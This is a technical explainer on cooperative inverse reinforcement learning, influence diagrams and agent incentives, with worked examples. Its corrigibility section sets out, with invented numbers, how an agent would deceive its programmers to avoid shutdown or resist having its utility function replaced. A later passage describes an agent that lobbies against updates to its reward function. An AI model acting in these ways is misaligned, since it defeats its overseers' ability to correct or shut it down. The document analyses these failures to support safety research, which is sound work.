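# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as an influence diagram: incentives to learn, to defer, and how they fail

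## Assistance games and influence diagrams: the background

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a human and a machine that act in the same environment and earn the same reward, although only the human knows what earns it. Recent papers tend to call such a model an assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) offered it as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, the problem of making a machine's objective match what people want. An influence diagram, an older tool from decision analysis, is a graph of a decision problem. Its arrows show how the variables affect each other and what the decision-maker knows. When a CIRL game is drawn this way, the arrows show which variables the machine could usefully learn about and which ones its actions can change.

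Designers normally have to write down an objective for a machine, and people are bad at writing down what they want. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues borrow an example from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, and the robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure of the purpose we gave it. In CIRL, the machine's fixed task is to maximise the human's reward, which it has to learn about while it acts, so the designer does not have to give it a specific purpose in advance.

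### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, an agent moves through a series of states, chooses an action in each, and receives a number called a reward. The designer supplies the reward function, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function from observed behaviour, which, as Arora and Doshi (2018) note in their survey, spares the designer from specifying it by hand. The inference is never unique, because a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits anything a person might do. Ng and Russell (2000) call this degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and they added heuristics that pick the reward function under which the observed behaviour most clearly beats the alternatives.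 *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reviews the alignment of language models as an IRL problem, with neural networks learning a reward model from human data.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two problems with having a robot watch people, run IRL and then pursue the reward it infers. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee in the morning would end up wanting coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective to maximize reward for the human. The second, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes the person being watched performs the task efficiently, as if alone. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher explains the steps and shows where the spare supplies are, and a good pupil asks what an unfamiliar button does. Plain IRL leaves out these interactions because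 it assumes the robot only watches the human do the task.

### The CIRL game

CIRL makes both of them players. Formally, a CIRL game consists of

- a set S of world states;
- a set of actions for the human, A^H, and one for the agent, A^R (R for "robot");
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), the probability of each next state given the present state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, each of which stands for one way the human's preferences might be;
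- a reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the same for both players;
- a prior P_0(s_0, θ), the joint probability of starting states and parameters;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward t steps away count γ^t times its face value.

Play begins with a draw of s_0 and θ from P_0. The human observes θ and the agent does not, though both know the prior. At every step both players see the current state, choose their actions, and then see what the other did. The parameter θ stays the same throughout. Both players receive the reward, but the agent does not see it: its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, takes past states and actions as input and nothing else. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, point out that the agent may therefore still be unsure at the very end how much reward it produced. The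 human's policy takes the same history plus θ. Together the two policies should maximise

E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ) ],

the expected discounted sum of the shared reward. No term in this sum pays the human for teaching or the agent for learning. Both can be worthwhile anyway, because better-informed actions by the agent raise the reward of both.

Computing the best pair of policies for a game in which two players hold different private information is among the hardest problems in the field, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it is easier for CIRL. The only private information is θ, so the game reduces to a decision problem for one imaginary coordinator with |S| × |Θ| hidden states (a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP). Some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the agent's belief about θ, though POMDPs are still hard to solve.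 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that an optimal pair assumes the human and the agent coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ, and no designer can program the human.

Versions of the game differ in small ways that matter later. In the 2016 definition, both players choose at once. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the human moves first at each step, so the agent can respond to that move. An earlier model by Fern and colleagues (2014), the hidden-goal MDP, treats the human as part of the environment and so leaves out any motive the human has to teach the agent.

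For years researchers could solve only very small assistance games, with around ten possible values of θ. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in Minecraft where θ is the plan of a house and has over 10^400 possible values. With a simulated human, their assistant built about 27% of the target house and cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158. They recommend assistance games as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots, because a system trained on feedback can score well by misleading the people who rate it. In an assistance game the score depends on the true θ, regardless of what the human believes. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives methods by which human and assistant can both learn near-optimal policies over repeated play.

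### Influence diagrams: an umbrella and a forecast

*12.3 Sequential Decisions*, a chapter section in an online AI textbook, works through in full the standard teaching example of an influence diagram, in which someone must decide whether to take an umbrella. The diagram has four nodes. Weather and Forecast are chance nodes (ovals), whose values the decision-maker does not choose. Umbrella is a decision node (a rectangle), and Utility, the quantity to maximise, is a utility node (a diamond). Arrows run from Weather to Forecast, because the forecast depends on the coming weather, and from Weather and Umbrella to Utility, because how the day turns out depends on both.

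One more arrow runs from Forecast to Umbrella. Unlike the others, it is an information link, because it points into a decision node. An information link shows what the agent knows when it decides, and many authors draw it dotted. There is no arrow from Weather to Umbrella because the agent decides in the morning, before it can see the afternoon's weather.

The chance of rain is 0.3. On dry days the forecast is sunny, cloudy or rainy with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1; on wet days the probabilities are 0.15, 0.25 and 0.6. Leaving the umbrella at home is worth 100 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. Taking it is worth 20 on a dry day and 70 on a wet one. Bayes' rule gives the chance of rain after each forecast. For example, the probability of a sunny forecast and rain is 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045, and the probability of a sunny forecast and no rain is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the chance of rain given a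 sunny forecast is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.49), or about 8%.

| Forecast | How often | Chance of rain | Utility if taken | Utility if left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0.535 | 8% | 24.2 | 91.6 |
| Cloudy | 0.215 | 35% | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Rainy | 0.25 | 72% | 56 | 28 |

A policy fixes a choice for every forecast, so there are eight possible policies here. The best one is to take the umbrella only when the forecast is rainy. Its expected utility is the average over forecasts, 0.535 × 91.6 + 0.215 × 65.1 + 0.25 × 56 = 77. Without a forecast, the best choice is to leave the umbrella at home every day, which has an expected utility of 70. The difference of 7 is the forecast's value of information.

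In a causal influence diagram, unlike influence diagrams in general, every arrow except the information links must stand for causal influence. According to Everitt and colleagues, such a diagram is drawn correctly if there is a directed path from one node to another exactly when an outside intervention on the first could affect the second. For example, bribing the forecaster would change the forecast and might change the choice about the umbrella, but neither change would affect the afternoon's weather. The diagram should therefore have no path from Forecast or Umbrella to Weather.

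### When one variable carries information about another

We can learn about rain from the forecast even though the forecast does not cause rain. Information can therefore travel along paths that causal influence cannot, including backwards along arrows. The rule for when it can do so is called d-separation.

A path between two nodes can follow arrows in either direction. If the path passes through a node W as a chain (X → W → Y) or a fork (X ← W → Y), observing W blocks it. If two arrows on the path meet at W (X → W ← Y), W is a collider, and the path is blocked unless W or a node downstream of it is observed. Two nodes are d-separated, given what has been observed, when every path between them is blocked. Neither node then carries any further information about the other.

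Forecast and Utility are joined by a fork, Forecast ← Weather → Utility. The decision-maker does not observe the weather, so the fork is open and the forecast is useful. If the decision-maker could reliably observe the afternoon's weather, the fork would close and the forecast would add nothing. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) call such an observation nonrequisite, meaning that it is d-separated from the utility downstream of the decision, given the decision and everything else the agent observes.

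Colliders are less intuitive. Suppose a broken barometer can also produce a forecast of rain, and barometers are equally likely to break in any weather. Learning that the barometer is broken then gives you no information about the weather unless you have heard the forecast. If the forecast was rain, learning about the fault makes rain less likely, because the fault explains the forecast away. A person's behaviour is also a collider, since it depends on both what the person wants and the situation. An observer who is mistaken about the situation will therefore draw mistaken conclusions about what the person wants.

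If two variables are d-separated given what is already known, learning one gives no information about the other, whatever the probabilities, but if they are not d-separated, it may. Everitt and colleagues prove that in diagrams with a single decision, whenever the graph allows an observation to be useful, some choice of probabilities and utilities makes it useful. Other choices can make it worthless. For example, the forecast is useless to someone who does not mind getting wet, even though the diagram is the same.

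### Structural causal influence models

A diagram on its own contains no numbers. A structural causal influence model, as Everitt and colleagues define it in *Agent Incentives*, adds a function to every node except the decision. The function computes the node's value from its parents and its own noise term. All randomness comes from these noise terms, which are independent of each other. For example, the forecast becomes a fixed function of the weather and of whatever makes forecasters err that day. The decision node has no function until the agent picks a policy, which then serves as its function.

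This lets us ask what would have happened on a particular day. Say the forecast was sunny, the umbrella stayed at home and it rained, giving a utility of 0. If we keep that day's noise fixed but set the forecast to "rainy", the weather is unchanged, the policy takes the umbrella, and the utility is 70. Probabilities alone do not settle such questions about a particular day.

Nested counterfactuals can isolate one route by which a decision has its effect. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts to a user. The posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's opinions. One can compute how many clicks the ordinary post would get if a different, polarising post had shaped the user's opinions. Any difference from the ordinary number of clicks is due to the changed opinions alone. The formal definition of an instrumental control incentive, an incentive to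 influence one variable for the sake of utility, uses this construction.

### Updating on one human action

In a CIRL game the human's action does the job of the forecast. The agent cannot see θ, but it sees what the human does, and it updates by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | a^H, s) ∝ P(θ | s) × P(a^H | s, θ).

The first factor on the right is the prior. The second is the human model, or likelihood, which is the agent's assumption about how likely a human with preferences θ is to take each action in situation s.

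Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the update with paperclips and staples. The human makes two items, and then the agent makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the agent starts with every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. At this point the mixed batch is best, worth 50 against an expected 45 for 90 of either item. Suppose the agent knows that the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips if θ is above 2/3. If it sees two staples, it rules out every θ above 1/3. The remaining values are still equally likely, so the mean of θ falls from 1/2 to 1/6. The agent then makes 90 staples, because their expected value is now 90 × 5/6 = 75, while the mixed batch is still worth 50.

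The cut-offs at 1/3 and 2/3 were only for illustration. A human who considers just her own two items makes one of each only if θ is exactly 1/2. At θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and a mixed pair 1.00. But if she makes the staples, the agent follows with 90 more, worth 45.9, and if she makes the mixed pair, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She should therefore give up the 0.02 and make the mixed pair. Over both rounds, the mixed pair is worth 51 and the staples 92(1 − θ), so the mixed pair is better when θ is above 41/92 and, by symmetry, below 51/92. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report this range for the optimal equilibrium and use it to prove that acting like an expert who works alone can be the wrong way to behave in front of a learner.

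Real people don't follow a cut-off rule exactly, so most of this literature uses a Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × Q). Q is the value of the action to a human with preferences θ, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If β is 0, she acts at random and the agent learns nothing. Suppose the agent thinks θ is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75, and sees her choose two staples, which are worth 1.5 to her if θ is 0.25 and 0.5 if θ is 0.75. The probability that θ is 0.25 then rises from 50% to 73% if the agent assumes β = 1, and to 99% if it assumes β = 5, even though her action is the same in both cases.

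Even a perfectly reliable human may be unable to get her meaning across. In the example that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give, a human and a robot stack blocks towards one of two shapes. At a certain point the shape she wants requires a block at the side, while the other shape allows a block at the side or on top. If the robot assumes that she builds as though alone, then a side block has probability 1 under her shape and 1/2 under the other, and a robot that gave her shape probability b now gives it

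b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

If b starts at 1/4, she can raise it to at most 0.4. A block on top would be worse because it rules out her shape. Whenever b starts below 1/3, the robot ends up building the wrong shape whatever she does, so Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the robot incorrigible in the short term.

### Corrigibility, and why a fixed goal works against it

The term corrigibility, as used here, comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). The paper defines a corrigible agent as one that tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. Such an agent does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least to notify the programmers of the fault. It also preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, so any subsystem or successor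 it builds must be corrigible too.

An agent that maximises a fixed utility function tends to fail this definition, even without a survival instinct. Suppose its function is U and the programmers, having noticed a mistake, want to replace U with V. The agent ranks its options by U, and a future in which it pursues V will usually contain less of what U measures, so it ranks preventing the replacement above allowing it. Understanding that the programmers meant V all along does not change this ranking, because U does not include what they meant.

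Soares and colleagues show that the obvious fix, rewarding the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button, is sensitive to the size of the reward. To illustrate with invented numbers, an agent expects 100 if it keeps running and 40 if the programmers press the button, and the chance that they press it is one half, for an average of 70. The agent can mislead them, which cuts that chance to a tenth but lowers the value of running to 95. It does so because its average rises to 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 = 89.5. If shutdown is instead worth 200, the agent does better by getting itself shut down, perhaps by frightening the programmers into pressing the button. Neither trick helps in this example if shutdown is worth exactly 100, as much as continuing to run. Soares and colleagues do not favor adding penalties for deception either, since the agent would still gain by finding a way to mislead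 people that the penalty doesn't cover.

CIRL starts with an agent that is unsure of its utility function and looks to humans to learn it. Soares and colleagues had considered this kind of uncertainty a year earlier and thought it insufficient. Their example is an agent told to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, whose programmers trust that they can always voice their displeasure if it does something alarming. The agent may need to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist being turned off while drugging them. The mistake is in the rule it uses to decide what to do, and nothing it learns under that rule will correct the rule. In a CIRL agent, the rule consists of the prior, the reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) and the human model, all of which designers must write by hand or train from data.

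## The diagram of a CIRL game, node by node

The diagram of a CIRL game resembles the umbrella diagram repeated at every time step, with the human's preferences in place of the weather and her behaviour in place of the forecast. Everitt and colleagues drew it in 2019 by taking the diagram of an ordinary reinforcement learning problem and adding a node for the human's action at each step and a single node, Θ, for her preferences.

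### The nodes and arrows

In the ordinary diagram, step i has a state S_i, an agent action A_i and a reward R_i. The reward depends on the state, so an arrow runs from S_i to R_i. The next state depends on the current state and the action, so arrows run from S_i and A_i to S_{i+1}. An information link from S_i to A_i shows that the agent sees the state before it acts. The pattern repeats until the task ends.

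CIRL adds the human's action A_i^H at each step, along with these arrows:

- Θ → R_i at every step, because her preferences determine how much a state is worth;
- Θ → A_i^H, an information link, because she knows her preferences when she acts;
- S_i → A_i^H, also an information link, because she sees the state;
- A_i^H → S_{i+1}, because what she does changes the world;
- A_i^H → A_{i+1} and all later agent actions, information links again, because the agent sees what she did.

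The agent also needs links from earlier states, since it can't interpret an action without knowing the situation she was in.

In this version, actions affect the reward only by changing the state. In the formal definition, the reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) can depend directly on the actions, which would require additional arrows from A_i and A_i^H to R_i. No arrow joins the two actions in the same step, because both players choose at the same time. If the human moves first, as in the version by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, an information link runs from A_i^H to A_i.

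### What the missing arrows mean

A missing arrow from X to Y is a stronger claim than an arrow, because it rules out any direct influence of X on Y. An arrow allows such influence but doesn't require it.

No information link runs from Θ to any of the agent's actions, so the agent's policy cannot take θ as an input. If this link existed, the human would have nothing to teach. The agent must instead learn about rewards from the human's behaviour, through the fork A_i^H ← Θ → R_j.

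No arrow runs from any action to Θ, so nothing the agent does, including persuading, frightening or drugging the human, can change what counts as reward. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable only if a directed path leads from its decision through that variable to its utility, a criterion restated in *MONA* (2025), a paper on reward hacking. No such path passes through Θ, so the agent has no such incentive on it. Preferences may still change over time by themselves. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives the human a new θ in every round but fixes the whole sequence before play begins. The diagram then has a row of preference nodes, none of which any action can affect. A later section discusses whether the agent's actions can affect real preferences.

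The agent also has no information link from any reward. Everitt and colleagues call such links essential in ordinary reinforcement learning with an unknown reward function, because the agent learns the function from past rewards. In CIRL, these links would make the human's teaching largely unnecessary. In the paperclip example, an agent that made 90 paperclips and saw its reward of 90θ could divide by 90 to find θ.

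An agent can maximise a reward it never sees by computing the expected reward of each option from its belief about Θ. Everitt and colleagues call the utility of an agent in such a diagram "a kind of fiction". An agent that has finished its training often receives no reward signal, but treating it as if it were still maximising one can be a good way to predict what it will do.

### Comparison with reward modelling

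Reward modelling is the approach behind reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare the agent's behaviour, their feedback trains a reward model M, and the agent maximises the output of M. Everitt and colleagues write the feedback at step i as

D_i = G(S_1, A_1, …, S_i, A_i; Θ),

where G is whatever process turns a person's preferences and the agent's past behaviour into feedback. The reward is

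R_i = M(S_i | D_1, …, D_{i−1}).

If we read the feedback D_i as the human's action A_i^H, the two diagrams have nearly the same nodes, but the arrows differ.

| | CIRL | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|
| From Θ to the reward | Direct arrow at every step | Only through the feedback |
| From the human's output to the next state | Arrow | No arrow |
| From the human's output to later rewards | Only through the state | Direct arrow |
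| Rewards shown to the agent | Never | Yes |

Suppose an assistant's report contains a mistake that its reader cannot spot, and she rates the report highly. In reward modelling, her rating trains M, so similar reports earn more reward. In CIRL, her rating can only change what the agent believes. An agent with an accurate human model would know that she tends to rate flawed reports highly when the flaw is hard to see, so it would learn little from this rating. An agent with a poor human model would overvalue similar reports, just as the reward model does. CIRL therefore moves the problem from the objective to the human model, which helps only if the human model is good.

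In both diagrams, the agent can affect its reward by affecting what the human does. In reward modelling, a path runs from A_1 to the feedback D_1 and then directly to R_2. In CIRL, the path is longer. A_1 changes S_2, the human responds with A_2^H, her response changes S_3, and R_3 depends on S_3. Along this path, the agent gains only if her response makes the world better by the standard of Θ.

Everitt and colleagues left the reward model out of their diagram to keep it simple, which is legitimate because the arrows from the feedback to the rewards already represent its effect. They had to include Θ, however, because two ratings by the same person tend to agree even though neither causes the other, and the diagram could not account for this without Θ as their common cause.

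### The human as a decision-maker or as a chance node

So far the human has had decision nodes of her own, which makes this a multi-agent influence diagram. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) draws the same adversary both as a chance node in an ordinary influence diagram and as a second decision-maker in a multi-agent one. Only the multi-agent version treats the adversary's choice as strategic. We can also draw the human in CIRL either way.

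A decision node has no probabilities until we specify a policy, so a causal influence diagram gives a joint distribution over all its variables only together with the agent's policy (*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, 2026). With two decision-makers, we need two policies. If we fix the human's policy as a table of probabilities P(a^H | s, θ), her decision node becomes a chance node, drawn as an oval instead of a rectangle, and the information links into it become ordinary causal arrows. The agent is then the only decision-maker left, and it must find the best response to this table.

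Most practical work does this. Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the human's policy depends only on the state and θ, and define the assistant's best response to it. They cite the 2016 CIRL paper for the claim that some optimal human policy depends on nothing else. That paper's result is weaker because it also lets the optimal policies depend on the agent's belief. The difference matters for teaching, since a human who has got her meaning across should stop explaining and get on with the work. If the state contains no record of what she has explained, a policy based only on the state and θ gives her no way to decide when to stop.

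### What the chance node hides

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a cooking example. A human wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes), and a robot has to help her make it without knowing which she wants. At each step, each of them can prepare one ingredient or wait. The robot starts by preparing meat, which both recipes need. The table shows the probabilities of the human's first action in two cases: when she cooks as though alone, picking at random among useful ingredients, and when she follows the optimal CIRL policy.

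| First action | Alone, soup | Alone, sandwich | CIRL, soup | CIRL, sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bread | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tomatoes | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If she cooks as though alone and chooses bread, a robot that started at 50% for each recipe should raise its probability for the sandwich only to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 60%. In the CIRL solution, she waits if she wants a sandwich. Waiting prepares no food, but the robot can infer that she wants a sandwich, because she would have prepared tomatoes if she had wanted soup. In Malik and colleagues' experiments with three ingredients, the CIRL pair always made the right dish, while the pair in which she cooked as though alone failed up to half the time.

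Waiting works only if the robot interprets it correctly. If the robot expects her to cook as though alone, another action would be better. So her table of probabilities changes when the robot's policy changes, even though the state, her preferences and every arrow into her action stay the same. If we draw her as a chance node and fill in one of these tables, the diagram doesn't show that changing the robot could make the table wrong. Malik and colleagues note, in discussing algorithms, that once the human plans for changes in the robot's belief, the dynamics of her "environment" depend on what the robot intends to do, and the problem is no longer an ordinary POMDP.

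### Mechanised diagrams

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) shows this dependence in mechanised diagrams, which give every node an extra parent for the rule that produces its value. For a decision node the extra parent is the policy, and for any other node it is the probability table. Arrows can run between these extra nodes, including from one player's policy to the other's.

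Their main example is a job market. A worker who is either hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university, and a firm's hiring system sees the degree but not the temperament. CIRL has the same structure, with a hidden variable, a player who knows it and acts, and a player who sees only the action. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also treats an assistance game as this kind of signalling game, with the human as sender and the robot as receiver. The main difference it notes is that the robot aims to maximise the sender's utility.

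In the job market game, a job is worth 5 to the worker, and going to university lowers his payoff by 1 if he is hard-working and by 2 if he is lazy. If the firm hired only graduates, a hard-working applicant would gain 4 by studying and a lazy one would gain 3, so both would study and the firm could not use the degree to tell them apart. In CIRL the human has no such reason to fake a signal, because her own reward falls if the robot misreads her.

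Hammond and colleagues use a d-separation test to find out whether the best choice of one policy depends on another. In one round of CIRL, the human acts and then the agent responds. The agent sees her action, which is a collider between her policy and Θ. Observing it opens the path from her policy through Θ to the reward, so the agent's best policy depends on hers. Her best policy also depends on the agent's, because the agent's policy affects its action and therefore the reward. The two policy nodes therefore point at each other, forming a cycle that mechanised causal diagrams allow but ordinary ones do not.

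A cycle can have more than one solution. If two actions could signal soup equally well, human and robot could settle on either, and a robot trained on one convention would misread a human who uses the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned about this coordination problem. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid it by computing the policies in sequence. They start with a human who acts as though alone, then compute a robot that interprets her actions that way, a human who anticipates this robot, and finally a robot that expects this second human. In their block-building example, the first robot could build the wrong shape whatever the human did. The final robot becomes certain of the right shape after a single side block, in the limit where the human always picks her best option. They prove that stopping there is optimal if every goal then has its own signal and the human loses no reward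 by signalling, which was not the case with paperclips and staples.

Mechanised diagrams also distinguish changing an action from changing a policy. If we intervene on a single action after both policies are in place, the other player's policy stays the same, but if we change a policy before the other player has chosen hers, she can adapt. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) uses such diagrams to represent commitment, in which one player fixes a policy before the game begins. A company that releases an assistant has made this kind of commitment. People will adjust how they talk to the assistant, so a human model based on how they talked to the previous version may no longer fit.

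### Reducing the game to one decision-maker

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an imaginary coordinator to get a single decision-maker without fixing the human's policy in advance. The coordinator sees everything that both players see but does not know θ. At every step, it picks an action for the agent and a decision rule δ for the human, which lists one action for every possible θ. The human looks up her own θ and takes the matching action. In the cooking game, one rule is "bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup".

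When the coordinator sees her action a^H, it can rule out every θ for which the list gave a different one. If b is the belief before the action, the new belief is

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) if δ(θ) = a^H, and 0 otherwise.

In the resulting POMDP, only θ is uncertain, because everyone can see the state. The belief b about θ is a sufficient statistic, meaning that the coordinator can choose as well from b and the current state as it could from the full history. With two recipes, b is a single number, the probability of one of them.

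The price is the number of lists. With |A^H| human actions and |Θ| possible preferences there are |A^H|^|Θ| of them, and the coordinator also has to choose one of |A^R| agent actions, so it has

|A^H|^|Θ| × |A^R|

options at every step. With two ingredients and the option to wait, that is 27 for two recipes and 2,187 for six. Malik and colleagues found that standard exact value iteration took about 4 seconds with two recipes and 395 seconds with three, and ran out of memory with four.

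They then removed the lists. The algorithm plans backwards from the end of the game, so when it evaluates a human action, it has already computed how the agent would respond. Since the human knows θ, the algorithm can compute her best action directly instead of trying every list. This leaves |A^R| options per step without losing optimality, and solving a game with six recipes took 0.3 seconds. The change also allows for a human who isn't perfectly rational. Her choices can be noisy, as in the Boltzmann model, as long as their probabilities depend on how good each action is given the agent's future behaviour.

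Planning over beliefs still takes a lot of computation, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider it intractable for a robot that has to decide in real time. In the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, one of the coordinator's lists would have over 10^400 entries. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid the lists by fixing the human's policy, but then the human can't adapt her teaching to the assistant.

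### A running example

The later sections use an example small enough to calculate by hand. An assistant must decide whether to carry out a project for its owner. With probability p the project is good and worth +10 to her, and otherwise it is bad and worth −20. She knows which it is, but the assistant knows only p. It can carry out the project at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or leave the decision to her. If it leaves the decision to her, she says "go" or "stop", and with probability ε she says the wrong one by mistake.

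The diagram has four nodes: Θ (good or bad), the assistant's action A, the owner's instruction H and the reward R. One arrow runs from Θ to H, and Θ, A and H each have an arrow to R. To keep the diagram simple, H stands for the instruction the owner would give if asked, so it needs no arrow from A. If she spoke before the assistant chose, we would add an information link from H to A.

The probability of Θ = good is p and the probability of Θ = bad is 1 − p. The owner's table is the human model:

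| | H = go | H = stop |
|---|---|---|
| Θ = good | 1 − ε | ε |
| Θ = bad | ε | 1 − ε |

The reward table has no randomness in it:

| Assistant's action | Instruction | R if good | R if bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out the project | Either | +10 | −20 |
| Switch itself off | Either | 0 | 0 |
| Leave it to the owner | Go | +10 | −20 |
| Leave it to the owner | Stop | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the prior by the human model gives the probability of every combination of Θ and H:

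| | H = go | H = stop |
|---|---|---|
| Θ = good | p(1 − ε) | pε |
| Θ = bad | (1 − p)ε | (1 − p)(1 − ε) |

The owner is a chance node here because ε stays the same whatever policy the assistant follows. She is equally likely to err in either direction, which is a simplification, since a real owner might be more careful about a loss of 20 than about missing a gain of 10. The tables also assume that the assistant has the right values of p and ε. Hammond and colleagues similarly assume in their framework that all players know the parameters of the game, and they leave aside the complications of relaxing that assumption.

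### One graph, many probability tables

The example has the same four arrows whatever p and ε are, so we can't use the graph to tell the following cases apart. If ε is 0, the owner's instruction reveals whether the project is good. If ε is 1/2, her instruction is random and gives the assistant no information. If ε is 1, she always says the opposite of what she means, and an assistant that knew this should treat "stop" as evidence that the project is good. If p is 1, there is nothing left to learn. We can see from the graph that the assistant's action does not affect Θ, because that is true for every choice of numbers.

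Two agents that behave very differently can share a diagram. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) designed an agent whose reward function people can replace through an input terminal. This is not a CIRL agent, but the problem with its diagram is general. The agent runs a simulated car factory and starts with a reward function that values a petrol car at 2 and an electric car at 1. After six steps, people decide they prefer electric cars and upload a function that values a petrol car at −2. The agent can delay this update by giving up a tenth of its production to lobby against it.

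A baseline agent, which maximises whatever reward function is currently installed, lobbies as soon as lobbying has any effect, and if it is powerful enough the update never happens. Holtman's safer agent has an extra term in its reward that exactly offsets the value it expects to lose or gain from an update. It never lobbies in this simulated world, but it sometimes does in a second one. Holtman drew a causal influence diagram for the safer agent and found that it also fitted the baseline agent, because both have the same states, actions and rewards, with the same arrows between them. The agents differ in the function that computes the reward, which the diagram does not show.

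In the later paper *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) writes the name of a function or probability table above each node, so the diagram defines a complete model once those functions are given. He also draws two diagrams for each agent, one of the world it learns in and one of the world it plans in, and these may differ on purpose. In a CIRL diagram with the same notation, the prior would appear above Θ, the human model above each human action, and the reward function above each reward. A second diagram could then show the true versions of all three, which may differ from those the agent uses.

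## The incentive to learn what the human wants

A CIRL agent earns no reward for learning about θ. Any reason it has to learn comes from the arrows in the diagram and the probabilities and rewards attached to it. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define four concepts that separate what an agent would like to know from what it would try to change. For each concept, they give a test that uses only the graph and prove it correct.

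### Four notions and their tests

Take an agent with a single decision D, and let X be some other variable in its diagram.

- X has value of information if the agent's best expected utility rises when we add an information link from X to D. The definition leaves out variables that D can affect, because the new link would close a cycle.
- X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to X, meaning that some intervention on X would change what the agent does.
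- X has value of control if the agent's best expected utility rises when it may also choose the function that sets X.
- X has an instrumental control incentive if D makes a difference to utility by way of X. Formally, under every optimal policy, E[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E[U | pa] for some decision d. Here pa is what the agent observes, and X_d is the value X would take under decision d. The left side is the expected utility if X took that value while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision.

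The weather in the umbrella problem has three of the four incentives. Someone who knew the afternoon's weather would average 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 70 = 91, against 77 with the forecast, so knowing the weather is worth 14. Someone who could choose the weather would always choose a dry day, worth 100, so controlling the weather is worth 100 − 77 = 23. The weather also has a response incentive, because different weather would tend to produce a different forecast and so a different choice. It has no instrumental control incentive, because carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather.

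| Notion | What the graph must contain |
|---|---|
| Value of information | With a link from X to D added, X is not d-separated from the utility downstream of D, given D and the agent's other observations |
| Response incentive | A directed path from X to D, after we delete the information links from nonrequisite observations |
| Value of control | A directed path from X to a utility node, after the same deletion |
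| Instrumental control incentive | A directed path from D through X to a utility node |

A variable can have value of information without a response incentive, or a response incentive without value of information. Everitt and colleagues describe a university that predicts applicants' grades from their high school and gender. In their diagram, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of the education, and education affects the grade. Adding race to a predictor that already uses the school would not improve its predictions, so race has no value of information. It does have a response incentive, because a student of another race might have gone to a different school and received a different prediction. If the university removes the school from the predictor's inputs, race loses its response incentive and gains value of information.

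As with useful observations, a graph can rule out any of these incentives but cannot show that the agent has it. *Agent Incentives* therefore speaks of a graph "admitting" an incentive, and *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) calls a graph "compatible with" an incentive if some model on that graph has it. The tests also don't measure how strong an incentive is.

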